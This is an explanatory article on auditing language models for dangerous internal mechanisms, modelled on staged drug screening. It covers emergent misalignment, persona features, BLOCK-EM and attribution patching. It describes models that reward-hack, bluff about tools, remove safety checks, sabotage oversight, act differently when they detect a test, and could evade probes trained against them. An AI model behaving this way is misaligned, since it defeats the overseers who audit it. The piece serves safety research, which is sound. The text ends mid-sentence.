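# Staged screening for dangerous mechanisms inside AI models

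## Screening in stages, from drug laboratories to language models

Staged screening searches a very large collection of candidates for the few that matter. Every candidate gets a quick, error-prone test, and only those it flags go on to slower, more reliable tests. Drug companies built much of their early research around this design as automation spread. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* (St John-Campbell and Bhalay, 2025) puts the pace of screening in the late 1980s at a few hundred compounds a week, whereas a modern library can hold millions.

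AI safety researchers have a search problem of similar size. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has too many internal parts to study one at a time, and an auditor may need to know whether any of them makes the model lie to users or sabotage the code it writes. Researchers have built tools that correspond to most stages of a drug screen, but they usually present them in separate papers and seldom run them in sequence on one model.

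### A drug screen in numbers

Cdc42 is a protein that cells switch on and off. A second protein, IQGAP1, binds to it and keeps it on, which helps cancer cells migrate and invade. In *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction*, Sayedyahossein, Smith and colleagues (2022) looked for a molecule that would keep the two apart. They tagged each protein and added two fluorescent antibodies, one for each tag. When the proteins are bound together, the antibodies are close enough for energy to pass between them, and the mixture gives off light of a particular colour. A molecule that separates the proteins dims that light.

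The team tested about 78,500 molecules this way, each at four concentrations, and selected 439, or roughly 0.6%. To be selected, a molecule had to dim the signal by more than a set amount, emit no interfering light and contain no chemical groups considered problematic. The team then retested the 439 in the same assay at seven concentrations, and only 198, about 45%, worked again.

Some of those 198 compounds were still dimming the light for the wrong reason, for instance by knocking an antibody off its tag. So the team built two further tests in which the tags could not separate. One joined the two tags directly to each other, and the other put both tags on a single copy of Cdc42. Neither test had any IQGAP1 to separate from Cdc42, so a compound that still dimmed the light was presumably interfering with the measurement. These tests marked 99 compounds as false positives.

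The team chose 44 potent compounds from those that remained, representing the largest structural families, and tested them with a different method. They added each compound to the contents of broken-open human cells, pulled IQGAP1 out with an antibody and measured how much Cdc42 came out with it. Four of the 44 reduced the binding substantially. One of the four killed breast cancer cells just as readily when the cells had little IQGAP1, so its toxicity probably had nothing to do with the target, and the team dropped it. The other three slowed the growth and movement of cancer cells. Two of the original four bound directly to Cdc42, and one of these lowered the amount of active Cdc42 in cells.

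That last compound and the other molecule that bound Cdc42 had both dimmed the light in the counter-screen with the double-tagged protein, so on a strict reading they were artefacts. The researchers suspect that the tags had pulled copies of Cdc42 into pairs and that the molecules broke the pairs up, which would be a real effect on Cdc42. Rejecting every molecule that failed either counter-screen would have eliminated their best compound but not the toxic molecule, which had passed both.

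### What each stage is for

The first test, or primary screen, must require few enough resources to run on every candidate. Candidates that pass are called hits, and many of them are false. *Machine Learning Assisted Hit Prioritization for High Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* distinguishes false hits whose responses do not repeat from those whose responses are unrelated to the intended biological activity.

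A retest deals only with the first cause, because artefacts can repeat too. Rothenaigner and Hadian (2021) warn in a short guide for newcomers to screening that artefacts can even produce a convincing curve in which the effect rises with the dose. Removing them requires a counter-screen, a test designed to expose hits produced by the measurement itself. The usual method, as described above, is to remove the thing under study, keep the detection apparatus, and see which hits still give a signal.

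An orthogonal assay measures the same effect as the first test but uses a different principle. St John-Campbell and Bhalay recommend one for every hit. If the first test fixed the protein to a surface, for example, the confirming test should not, because both would share any errors the surface introduces. Rothenaigner and Hadian point out that slow follow-up tests are acceptable because so few compounds reach them.

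Another screen narrowed its candidates in proportions similar to those of the Cdc42 screen. In *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import*, Demeulemeester, Blokken and colleagues (2018) screened 25,608 molecules and got 409 hits. A retest eliminated 126, and a counter-screen for interference cut the list to 98. A second counter-screen, for specificity, tested whether each molecule also broke up an unrelated pair of proteins. That left 23 first-choice compounds and 25 in reserve. When the team bought fresh samples to represent the 12 structural classes among the 23, five did not reproduce the earlier result.

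### The same stages inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. One can treat this list as a point in a many-dimensional space, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that concepts correspond to directions in that space. A direction that tends to stand for one concept is called a feature.

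Models do not come with a list of their features, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to produce one. The SAE learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. The dictionary can contain millions of features (2.1 million in one published screen), and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. With a probe, researchers choose the property first, such as whether a statement is true, then gather labelled examples and train a small classifier to detect that property from the activations.

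SAEs and probes only read a model's activations, whereas other tools let researchers intervene on the model and observe the effect. Ablation removes a part's contribution. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to strengthen the feature. Activation patching replaces one part's activation with its value on a different input and measures the change in output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates patching on a network that classifies sounds, testing its modules one by one to find which drive the answer "vacuum cleaner". Each component needs its own run of the network, which is practical for a dozen modules but not for millions of features. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all the parts at once, using two forward runs and one backward run that computes how sensitive the output is to each activation.

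With these tools each stage of the drug screen has a rough counterpart.

| Stage | Question | Drug laboratory | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | Is there any signal? | One quick assay on every molecule | A cheap score for every feature, for example from attribution patching |
| Retest | Does it repeat? | Same assay, more doses | Same score on new prompts |
| Counter-screen | Did the method produce it? | Same detection, target removed | Same score where no real mechanism can exist, for example in a model with random weights |
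| Orthogonal assay | Does another principle agree? | Binding in cell contents | Steering, ablation or patching, judged by behaviour |
| Toxicity test | Is it just general damage? | Survival of cells with little of the target | Effect of the same edit on unrelated abilities |

The random-weight control in the table is important because some scores could produce hits even in a network that had learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes experiments in which some common scores for feature interpretability were about the same for trained and randomised models.

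The rule about orthogonal assays also applies to language models. A second probe on the same activations is only weak confirmation of the first because, like two surface-bound assays, they can share the same errors. An intervention provides a different kind of evidence by testing whether changing the activations changes the model's behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats SAE features as candidates that still need causal validation, which is roughly the status of a hit after the primary screen.

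Parts of this sequence are already routine. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) calls filtering features and then validating them by steering a well-established pipeline. Screening first can save a lot of computing time. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) studied directions for personality traits in open models, where a full sweep of steering strengths and layers took about 13 hours of processor time per trait. A quick check of the trait's strength in the unsteered model predicted most of the sweep's results and cut the number of steered generations about thirtyfold. Most of the check's errors only wasted computing time, by sending a trait to the full sweep unnecessarily. The paper still presents the check as a heuristic, not a substitute for the sweep.

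### What an auditor is looking for

Here, a dangerous mechanism is a part of a model, or a set of parts, that causes behaviour an auditor wants to rule out. A feature that represents deception is dangerous if it causes the model to deceive, but not merely because it represents deception, since a model needs some such feature to follow the plot of a crime novel.

The candidates in a screen can be parts of one model, as in the table above, but they can also be single inputs or runs, or whole models being considered for release. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that monitor activations during a task to detect reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward for a task by cheating. A probe's result applies to the whole run and doesn't identify which part of the model was responsible. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 examined a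 whole model before a release decision. Analyses of the internals indicated that the model registered some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

Screening results for one kind of candidate, such as conversations, do not apply to another, such as features or whole models. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, that rate cannot be used to estimate how many harmless features an SAE-based screen would flag. Confirming a few features also does not establish whether the whole model is safe to release.

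### Four measures of error

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dictionary holds 100,000 features and that 20 of them belong to dangerous mechanisms. A cheap test gives these results:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 | 1,000 | 1,016 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 98,980 | 98,984 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous candidates that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless candidates that it flags, here 1,000 of 99,980, or about 1%. Prevalence is the share of all candidates that are dangerous, here 0.02%. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that are dangerous, here 16 of 1,016, or 1.6%.

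So a test that clears 99% of harmless features still produces a list on which more than 98% of the entries are false, because so few features are dangerous. If 2,000 of the features were dangerous, the same test would flag 1,600 of them along with 980 harmless ones, and precision would rise to 62%. A primary screen with a decent error rate can therefore have very low precision on its own. Later stages raise precision but lose some sensitivity, since each new test can also miss dangerous features.

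The Cdc42 screen illustrates which of these quantities a laboratory can measure. The 45% confirmation rate is a step towards estimating precision, but it is not precision itself, because the confirmed hits included repeatable artefacts. Sensitivity remained unknown because the team did not follow up the 78,000 or so molecules that the first pass rejected, some of which may have been good. *Cell Painting-based bioactivity prediction boosts high-throughput screening hit-rates and compound diversity* notes the same asymmetry: follow-up assays can remove false positives, whereas false negatives are lost at the start.

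A drug company can tolerate missing some good leads because it needs only one, and the others are lost opportunities. But an auditor who misses one dangerous mechanism may approve a dangerous model. The auditor also cannot assume that there is anything to find, so an empty list could mean that the model is safe or that the screen is not sensitive enough.

### Why look inside at all

Reading a model's training data can miss the harm that training on it will do, although reading inputs and outputs is simpler than examining the model's internals. In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on answers based on a single false fact, such as Britain voting in 2016 to remain in the European Union. For each fact, they produced one set of training answers by instructing a model to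 assert the falsehood and another by describing a coherent world in which it was true. Neither set contained anything openly harmful, but training on the instructed version led to misaligned answers on unrelated questions. It did more damage than the coherent-world version on 11 of 12 facts.

The team then checked whether text classifiers would have caught the bad data, using 400 answers from each corpus for seven of the facts. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter made by Meta, flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact corpus. A judge built on the model GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25%, and most corpora scored zero on both. The tools were working: on risky financial advice they flagged 97.3% and 99.0%. (Llama Guard also flagged 48.8% of a corpus of prudent financial advice, so it seems to have been responding partly to the topic.)

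This is good evidence against relying on text filters for training data, but weaker evidence for internal methods in general, because one of those also failed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran each corpus through the model and measured how far the activations moved along directions for traits such as dishonesty and evil. Both false versions differed from the true ones, but the researchers could not tell from the measurements which would do more harm. Only sycophancy differed on every fact, and the researchers could not rule out that their instructions to the model that wrote the data had caused this.

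A probe on the fine-tuned model did better. It measured how far true statements still ranked above the implanted falsehood. The models in which this gap was largest tended to be the most misaligned, with a correlation across facts of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. But an auditor can simply question a model that has already been fine-tuned, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say that standard benchmarks could catch misalignment this broad. They note that a model that misbehaves only in particular circumstances is harder to catch, because the questions may never reproduce those circumstances.

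Reading a model's outputs is also becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use that text to spot trouble. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and gives this as a reason internal monitoring is more urgent. The day before, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar warning, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-deployment tests indicating that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

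### Where the analogy is weak

Each molecule in a chemist's library is tested in its own well, and what happens in one well does not affect the others. A model's features, by contrast, all belong to one computation, and the list of features depends partly on the method used to find them. An SAE can split a concept across several features, or a specialised feature can absorb part of a broader one, so an inactive feature does not prove that the concept is absent. A mechanism spread thinly over many features could score low on every one of them.

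Interactions between parts also complicate the confirming tests. If a model has two routes to the same behaviour, ablating one may change nothing, so a feature that the model uses will appear to play no part. Patching can produce the opposite error by identifying a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from 2024 in which patching changed a model's answer by sending a signal down a path that is dormant in normal operation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions of interpretability research, lists the absence of such dormant circuits among the things that patching studies assume. The nearest equivalent in a drug screen would be a molecule that works only in combination with another, which one-at-a-time testing also misses, but in a network it is normal for parts to work only in combination.

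Unlike a molecule, a language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations into readable text during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases in which the activations represented the situation as an evaluation but the written output gave no sign of it. An auditor who confirms hits by watching behaviour has to allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently under test.

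If a developer uses a probe's score as a training signal, the model may lose the behaviour the probe is meant to detect, or it may keep the behaviour and lose only the pattern that the probe detects. A deceptive model could pass a screen in the second way. Because the score improves in both cases, the auditor needs a test that was not used in training to tell them apart.

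## A complete example: from 2.1 million features to ten

Training a model on narrow bad data can make it behave badly in general. This effect, called emergent misalignment, occurred in the models that learned a single false fact and then gave misaligned answers on other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues named it in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

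Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for the features responsible for emergent misalignment. They used model diffing, which finds differences between the internals of two models, and screened the features in stages. They ranked all 2.1 million features in an SAE dictionary using a score that takes little compute, ran steering tests on the top 1,000, and ended up with ten.

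### Ranking the features

The team first trained several misaligned models. They had GPT-4o write obviously wrong answers to 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and mathematics. They added insecure code as a ninth dataset and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each of the nine. For comparison, they trained other copies on correct answers and on subtly wrong ones.

They measured misalignment with 44 prompts from Betley's group that might draw out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model's misalignment score is the percentage of its answers counted as misaligned.

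The same 44 prompts served for the first pass of the screen. The researchers ran them through the original model and a fine-tuned one, used the SAE to read the middle layer, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had changed. For feature *k* this activation shift is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\left[\bar z_k^{\,\text{tuned}}(x) - \bar z_k^{\,\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

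Here *E* is the set of prompts, and $\bar z_k(x)$ is the feature's activation averaged over the tokens of prompt *x*. If a feature averages 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.5 after it, its shift is 0.3. One run of the prompts through each model gives the shift of every feature at once, which is why this pass is cheap. (Other cheap first passes rank features by gradients, or use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models together.)

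Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's shift over the nine misaligned models and numbered the features from the largest increase (#1) down. They kept the top 1,000, about 0.05% of the dictionary.

A feature can shift a lot without being dangerous. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking on four open models and read the descriptions of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these features had no apparent connection to alignment and responded to things such as particular tokens or the layout of a conversation.

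### Testing in both directions

The next stage tests whether a feature causes the behaviour, by steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, \hat d_k$$

The activation at a token is *h*, and $\hat d_k$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The constant *s* is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a strength $\alpha$ of 0.4 adds a vector 40% as long as a typical activation. The researchers add this vector at every token.

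The researchers test a feature by steering in both directions. They add it to the original model to see whether misalignment appears, then subtract it from a misaligned model to see whether misalignment goes away. Using both tests helps because adding a feature could produce bad behaviour by a route that the fine-tuned model never uses, and subtracting one could work by suppressing something the bad answers happen to need, such as a willingness to give opinions. A feature that passes both tests is a better candidate, although steering evidence also has more general limits.

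Strong steering can also make a model produce gibberish, and because gibberish contains few misaligned answers, the broken model can look repaired. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed at most 10% of the steered model's answers to be incoherent. This limit also makes the comparison between features fairer, since some can be steered much more strongly than others before the answers become incoherent.

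They applied the tests in two rounds. First they added each of the 1,000 candidates to the original GPT-4o at a strength of 0.4 and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. Then they tried each of the 40 at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75, and chose the highest that stayed within the 10% limit. This required about 1,600 combinations of feature and strength, compared with 15,000 for testing all 1,000 candidates at every strength. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

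Subtracting these ten features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models but did not always eliminate it. According to OpenAI, subtracting the strongest feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but some remained in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI compares steering to a "blunt instrument" because strengths that produce misalignment sometimes also produce incoherent or truncated answers.

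The two halves of the test can also give conflicting results. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently repair misaligned versions of those models across training subjects. The fact that adding a feature causes a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the feature causes that behaviour in a particular fine-tuned model.

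### The ten features

The strongest of the ten was #10, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the model to play a character without rules. When the researchers added it to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comical villain.

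Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including in advice and fiction. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious or mocking. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters because they make bad advice more likely, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour.

The activation shift used in the first pass is useful for choosing a pool of candidates, but it does little to identify which ones matter. Nine features had larger increases in activation than the toxic persona feature, and none of them made the final ten. Six of the final ten ranked between #249 and #573, so a cut-off at 200 would have excluded them. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between a feature's rank and its effect when steered.

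Vetter and colleagues added a step in between. They read the features' descriptions and, across the four models, picked 126 candidates that seemed related to harm, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes. Of these, 25 (20%) caused misalignment when steered. In three of the models they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. The random features almost never caused misalignment. Their best misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, against 2% to 5% for the hand-picked ones. Reading descriptions evidently helps, but it would also miss a dangerous feature whose description sounded harmless.

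Some features in the open models caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. A "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while the model's worst fine-tuned version reached 35%. In Gemma 2 9B, three features each pushed the rate above 30%, compared with 27.5% for its worst fine-tuned version.

### Using one feature to judge whole models

Wang and colleagues had also trained models on good and bad advice. A single cut-off on how much the toxic persona feature rose correctly sorted all the models into aligned and misaligned. Several of the ten features could classify the models accurately from one of the 44 prompts, though everyday instructions unrelated to misalignment worked less well.

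The team had already used misaligned models from the same set in the ranking that led them to this feature, so the perfect score is not a test on fresh models. They report the single-prompt results as in-distribution, meaning that the test cases were of the same kind as those used to develop the method.

As a harder case, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that passes its tests dishonestly, for instance by skipping them or hardcoding the answers. This reward-hacking model scored 0% on the 44 prompts of the main misalignment test, so that test would have cleared it. But other tests showed that it had become more likely to bluff about questions that required tools it lacked, remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and invent facts about events after its training. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in one trained on honest code, but less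 active than in the broadly misaligned models.

That result is encouraging for an auditor, because a feature chosen for one kind of misbehaviour gave some warning of another. But it is only a difference between two averages, with no established threshold for raising an alarm. When the researchers reran the ranking on prompts from the three extra tests, they found two more features that mattered, neither of which was among the original ten. One responds to characters who deceive each other and was the second-best at increasing the bluffing about tools. The other responds to descriptions of crimes and was the best at increasing sabotage of oversight. A screen aimed at one behaviour can therefore miss features that matter more for another.

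The feature also gave an early signal when the team mixed good and bad training data. It rose noticeably once 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

Some models with poor scores did not activate the toxic persona feature. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, whether good or bad, some versions gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, along with a lot of incoherent text. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, because it almost disappeared when they excluded the incoherent models. An auditor who monitored only the toxic persona feature would have had no warning of these misaligned answers.

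### Prompts that already showed the problem

The screen's main weakness is that its designers knew what they were looking for. Both stages depended on the 44 prompts that already drew out the bad behaviour, first to rank the features and then to measure the effect of steering, and an auditor who suspects an unknown problem has no such prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the first stage depended on this advantage. They replaced the 44 prompts with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset and ranked the features again. The four strongest features all stayed in the top 100:

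| Feature | Rank with the 44 prompts | Rank with training examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |

Two of the other six dropped out of the top 1,000, so a screen with the same cut-off would have excluded them before steering. Training examples that contained the bad advice also helped the new ranking, and an auditor may not have such examples.

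The team did not run the steering stage without the 44 prompts and say they do not know how it would perform. Steering needs some behaviour to measure. Without one, an auditor could read through the top-ranked features for suspicious ones, which might have been enough here because the toxic persona feature is fairly easy to recognise. But reading alone would not show that any of those features causes harm.

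It also helped that the team had the model from before the fine-tuning, that the fine-tuning was short, and that the bad behaviour was common and easy to grade. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic training process would change a model more, and that a standard SAE might then no longer suit both versions.

The ranking also ignored every feature that became less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported steering tests on the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. The feature with the largest fall is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and seems to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring it repaired the misaligned models better than any other feature did, with both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of them.

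Subtracting many of the best repairing features from the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective. A screen that required features to pass both halves of the two-way test would have rejected them, much as strict counter-screening would have rejected the best compound in the Cdc42 work.

### BLOCK-EM: three stages and a harder test

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) rebuilt the pipeline on a smaller open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *BLOCK-EM*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used both halves of the two-way test to choose among features that rose and features that fell.

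| | Wang and colleagues | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 2.1 million | About 131,000 |
| Kept after ranking by shift | 1,000 that rose most | 250 that rose most and 250 that fell most |
| Kept after steering at fixed strength | 40 | About 80 |
| Kept after trying many strengths | 10 | 20 |

The first stage compared the original Llama with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice, using the same 44 prompts. In the second stage, each of the 500 candidates received a score that adds the two effects together:

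$$\text{score}(k) = \left[M_{\text{original}}^{\text{induce}} - M_{\text{original}}\right] + \left[M_{\text{tuned}} - M_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{repair}}\right]$$

Each *M* is a percentage of misaligned answers, and the superscripts mark the steered versions. If steering raises misalignment in the original model from 0% to 10% and lowers it in the fine-tuned model from 40% to 25%, the feature scores 10 + 15 = 25 points. For a feature that fell during fine-tuning, the signs reverse, so subtracting the feature should cause misalignment and adding it should repair the misalignment.

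A sum lets a feature score well on one effect alone. To choose the 20 features for their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore required each feature to have some effect in both directions within the 10% incoherence limit, then ranked the features that qualified by repair. They found that this rule and the simple sum gave similar results.

They then used the 20 features to change the training. They fine-tuned the original Llama on bad advice again, this time running a frozen copy of it on the same text for comparison. Whenever one of the selected features moved away from its level in the frozen copy, in the direction associated with misalignment, they added a penalty proportional to the square of the difference. They wanted the model to still learn to give bad advice on the chosen subject, but without becoming malicious elsewhere.

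Without the penalty, fine-tuning on financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. When the researchers used the 20 features from the financial model with a penalty between those two strengths, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the bad-advice task fell by about 4%. The researchers measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to select features, so the result does not just reflect a good fit to the original 44.

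The experiment also directly compared the full screen with its first stage. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 features with the largest shifts helped somewhat, but much less than penalising the 20 that had passed the steering tests. This is good evidence that the later stages are worth running, at least for a behaviour that the auditor can already measure.

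No single feature accounted for the effect. Misalignment dropped sharply when the researchers penalised 13 features instead of ten, but penalising only the three added features had little effect. Testing features one at a time had identified features worth blocking, but it did not show how many had to be blocked together.

### The misalignment returns

The 93% reduction came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes, one model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The penalty had stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again.

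The researchers considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning during training, which would make the penalty miss its target. The model might have started using other features at or before layer 20, where the researchers applied the penalty. Or the 12 layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce the behaviour by themselves.

The first explanation looked unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the model's activations well, although good reconstruction does not prove that every feature kept its meaning. To check the third explanation, they froze the later layers so that training could not change them, and misalignment still returned. They then used activation patching on the relapsed model. As it wrote each token, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers.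 The later layers were untouched, so they could not have been producing the behaviour without a signal from layer 20.

That left other features at layer 20 or earlier as the best explanation. A second run of the screen, on the relapsed model, supported this by finding 20 promising features. Their average score was 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Penalising a larger set of 100 features from both runs kept misalignment lower during prolonged training.

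An auditor who checked only the first 20 features could have missed the relapse.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to other training methods. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, as did Vetter and colleagues, whereas Wang and colleagues updated all of GPT-4o's weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-32B. They found a direction that causes emergent misalignment in that model too, but whether fine-tuning uses it depends on the method. A list of features from a model trained with one method therefore needs to be tested again on a model trained with the other.

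## The first pass: ranking every part of a model cheaply

Wang and colleagues still had the model from before fine-tuning, so they could rank 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning had changed their activity. An auditor with only one model can instead rank its parts by how much each affects the output. Activation patching measures this effect directly, one part at a time.

Models have so many parts that testing each one separately is slow. Neurons are among the smallest parts, and each computes a single number at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion neuron positions. Each neuron counts once per token, since it may matter at one token and not at another. Testing each position requires a separate run of the model, so even at a thousand runs a second,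 one prompt would take a month.

### Three runs for every part

Activation patching starts from two similar prompts. Kramár and colleagues, for example, prompted a model for the country that Barcelona is in, then for the country that Beijing is in. The researcher also chooses a score *M* for the output, such as the log probability of the answer "Spain". An auditor interested in deception might pair a prompt on which the model lies with a similar one on which it tells the truth, and score the lie.

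Let *a* be a part's activation on the first prompt, *a′* its activation on the second, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. The patching effect is the change in the score when that one part switches to its second value and the later layers respond:

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

A Taylor expansion rewrites the first term as a sum of simpler ones:

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

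The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how that rate itself changes, so it measures curvature. Attribution patching subtracts $M(a)$ and keeps only the gradient term:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

One forward run on each of the two prompts gives every *a* and *a′*, and one backward run gives every gradient. These three runs are enough to produce an estimate for each of the 2.7 billion positions.

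The same formula works for SAE features, with the gradient taken along the feature's direction. Features have an advantage over neurons because most are inactive at any given token and so have no effect there. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs in which 10 to 20 features were active at a time for a layer of 500 neurons. They are less confident about using attribution patching on large parts such as whole layers, where a patch makes a bigger change and a straight-line approximation is more likely to fail.

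After the ranking, the researcher patches the parts with the largest estimates for real, which exposes the false alarms but not the misses.

### How the gradient misses a large effect

A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but a patch can make a large one. The difference matters most where the model contains a function that goes flat, as it does in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and divides its attention among them in shares that add up to one. With two earlier tokens, the share that goes to the first is

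$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *z* is the amount by which the first token matches better than the second. Suppose that *z* is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the other, and let the score simply be the share. Patching lowers it from 0.998 to 0.119, a true effect of −0.88. But at *z* = 6 the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this by the change of −8 and gets −0.02, about a fortieth of the true effect. A head that had switched its attention almost completely would appear to have done nothing.

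Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, an open model. Their fix recalculates the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, it recovers the full −0.88. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less computing than two extra forward runs.

Misses also occur when a part influences the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate for the second route is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

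Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which adds one backward run for each layer and blocks the gradient that passes through that layer during the run. When they block the layer that carries the −9, the neuron's estimate rises to 10. They then average the absolute values of all the estimates, so a large value from one run cannot cancel against the others. In their example, GradDrop found the largest neurons that plain attribution patching had missed.

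AtP\* combines both repairs, and in 2024 it was the best of the methods the team compared. They tested it on models of up to 12 billion parameters and only a few sets of prompts, and also devised a way to bound the effects it might still miss. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because routes that cancel on one prompt usually do not cancel on another. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

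Averaging scores across prompts can hide parts that an auditor needs to find. A part that matters on only one prompt in a hundred gets a low average even if every measurement is exact. Kramár and colleagues saw parts that responded only to a particular name, and a mechanism with a rare trigger would look much the same. Keeping each part's largest score as well as its average would make such a mechanism easier to see, but would also produce more false alarms.

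### Finding the bad estimates

AtP\* fixes two known failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to predict which estimates are wrong, whatever the cause. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that the curvature at the patched part barely predicts the error. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature.

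Their procedure, Screen–Flag–Fix, begins with attribution patching on every part. It then computes a reliability score, which compares the first term that attribution patching leaves out with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score of 1 means that the missing term is as large as the estimate. The fix for a flagged part is to add the missing term back:

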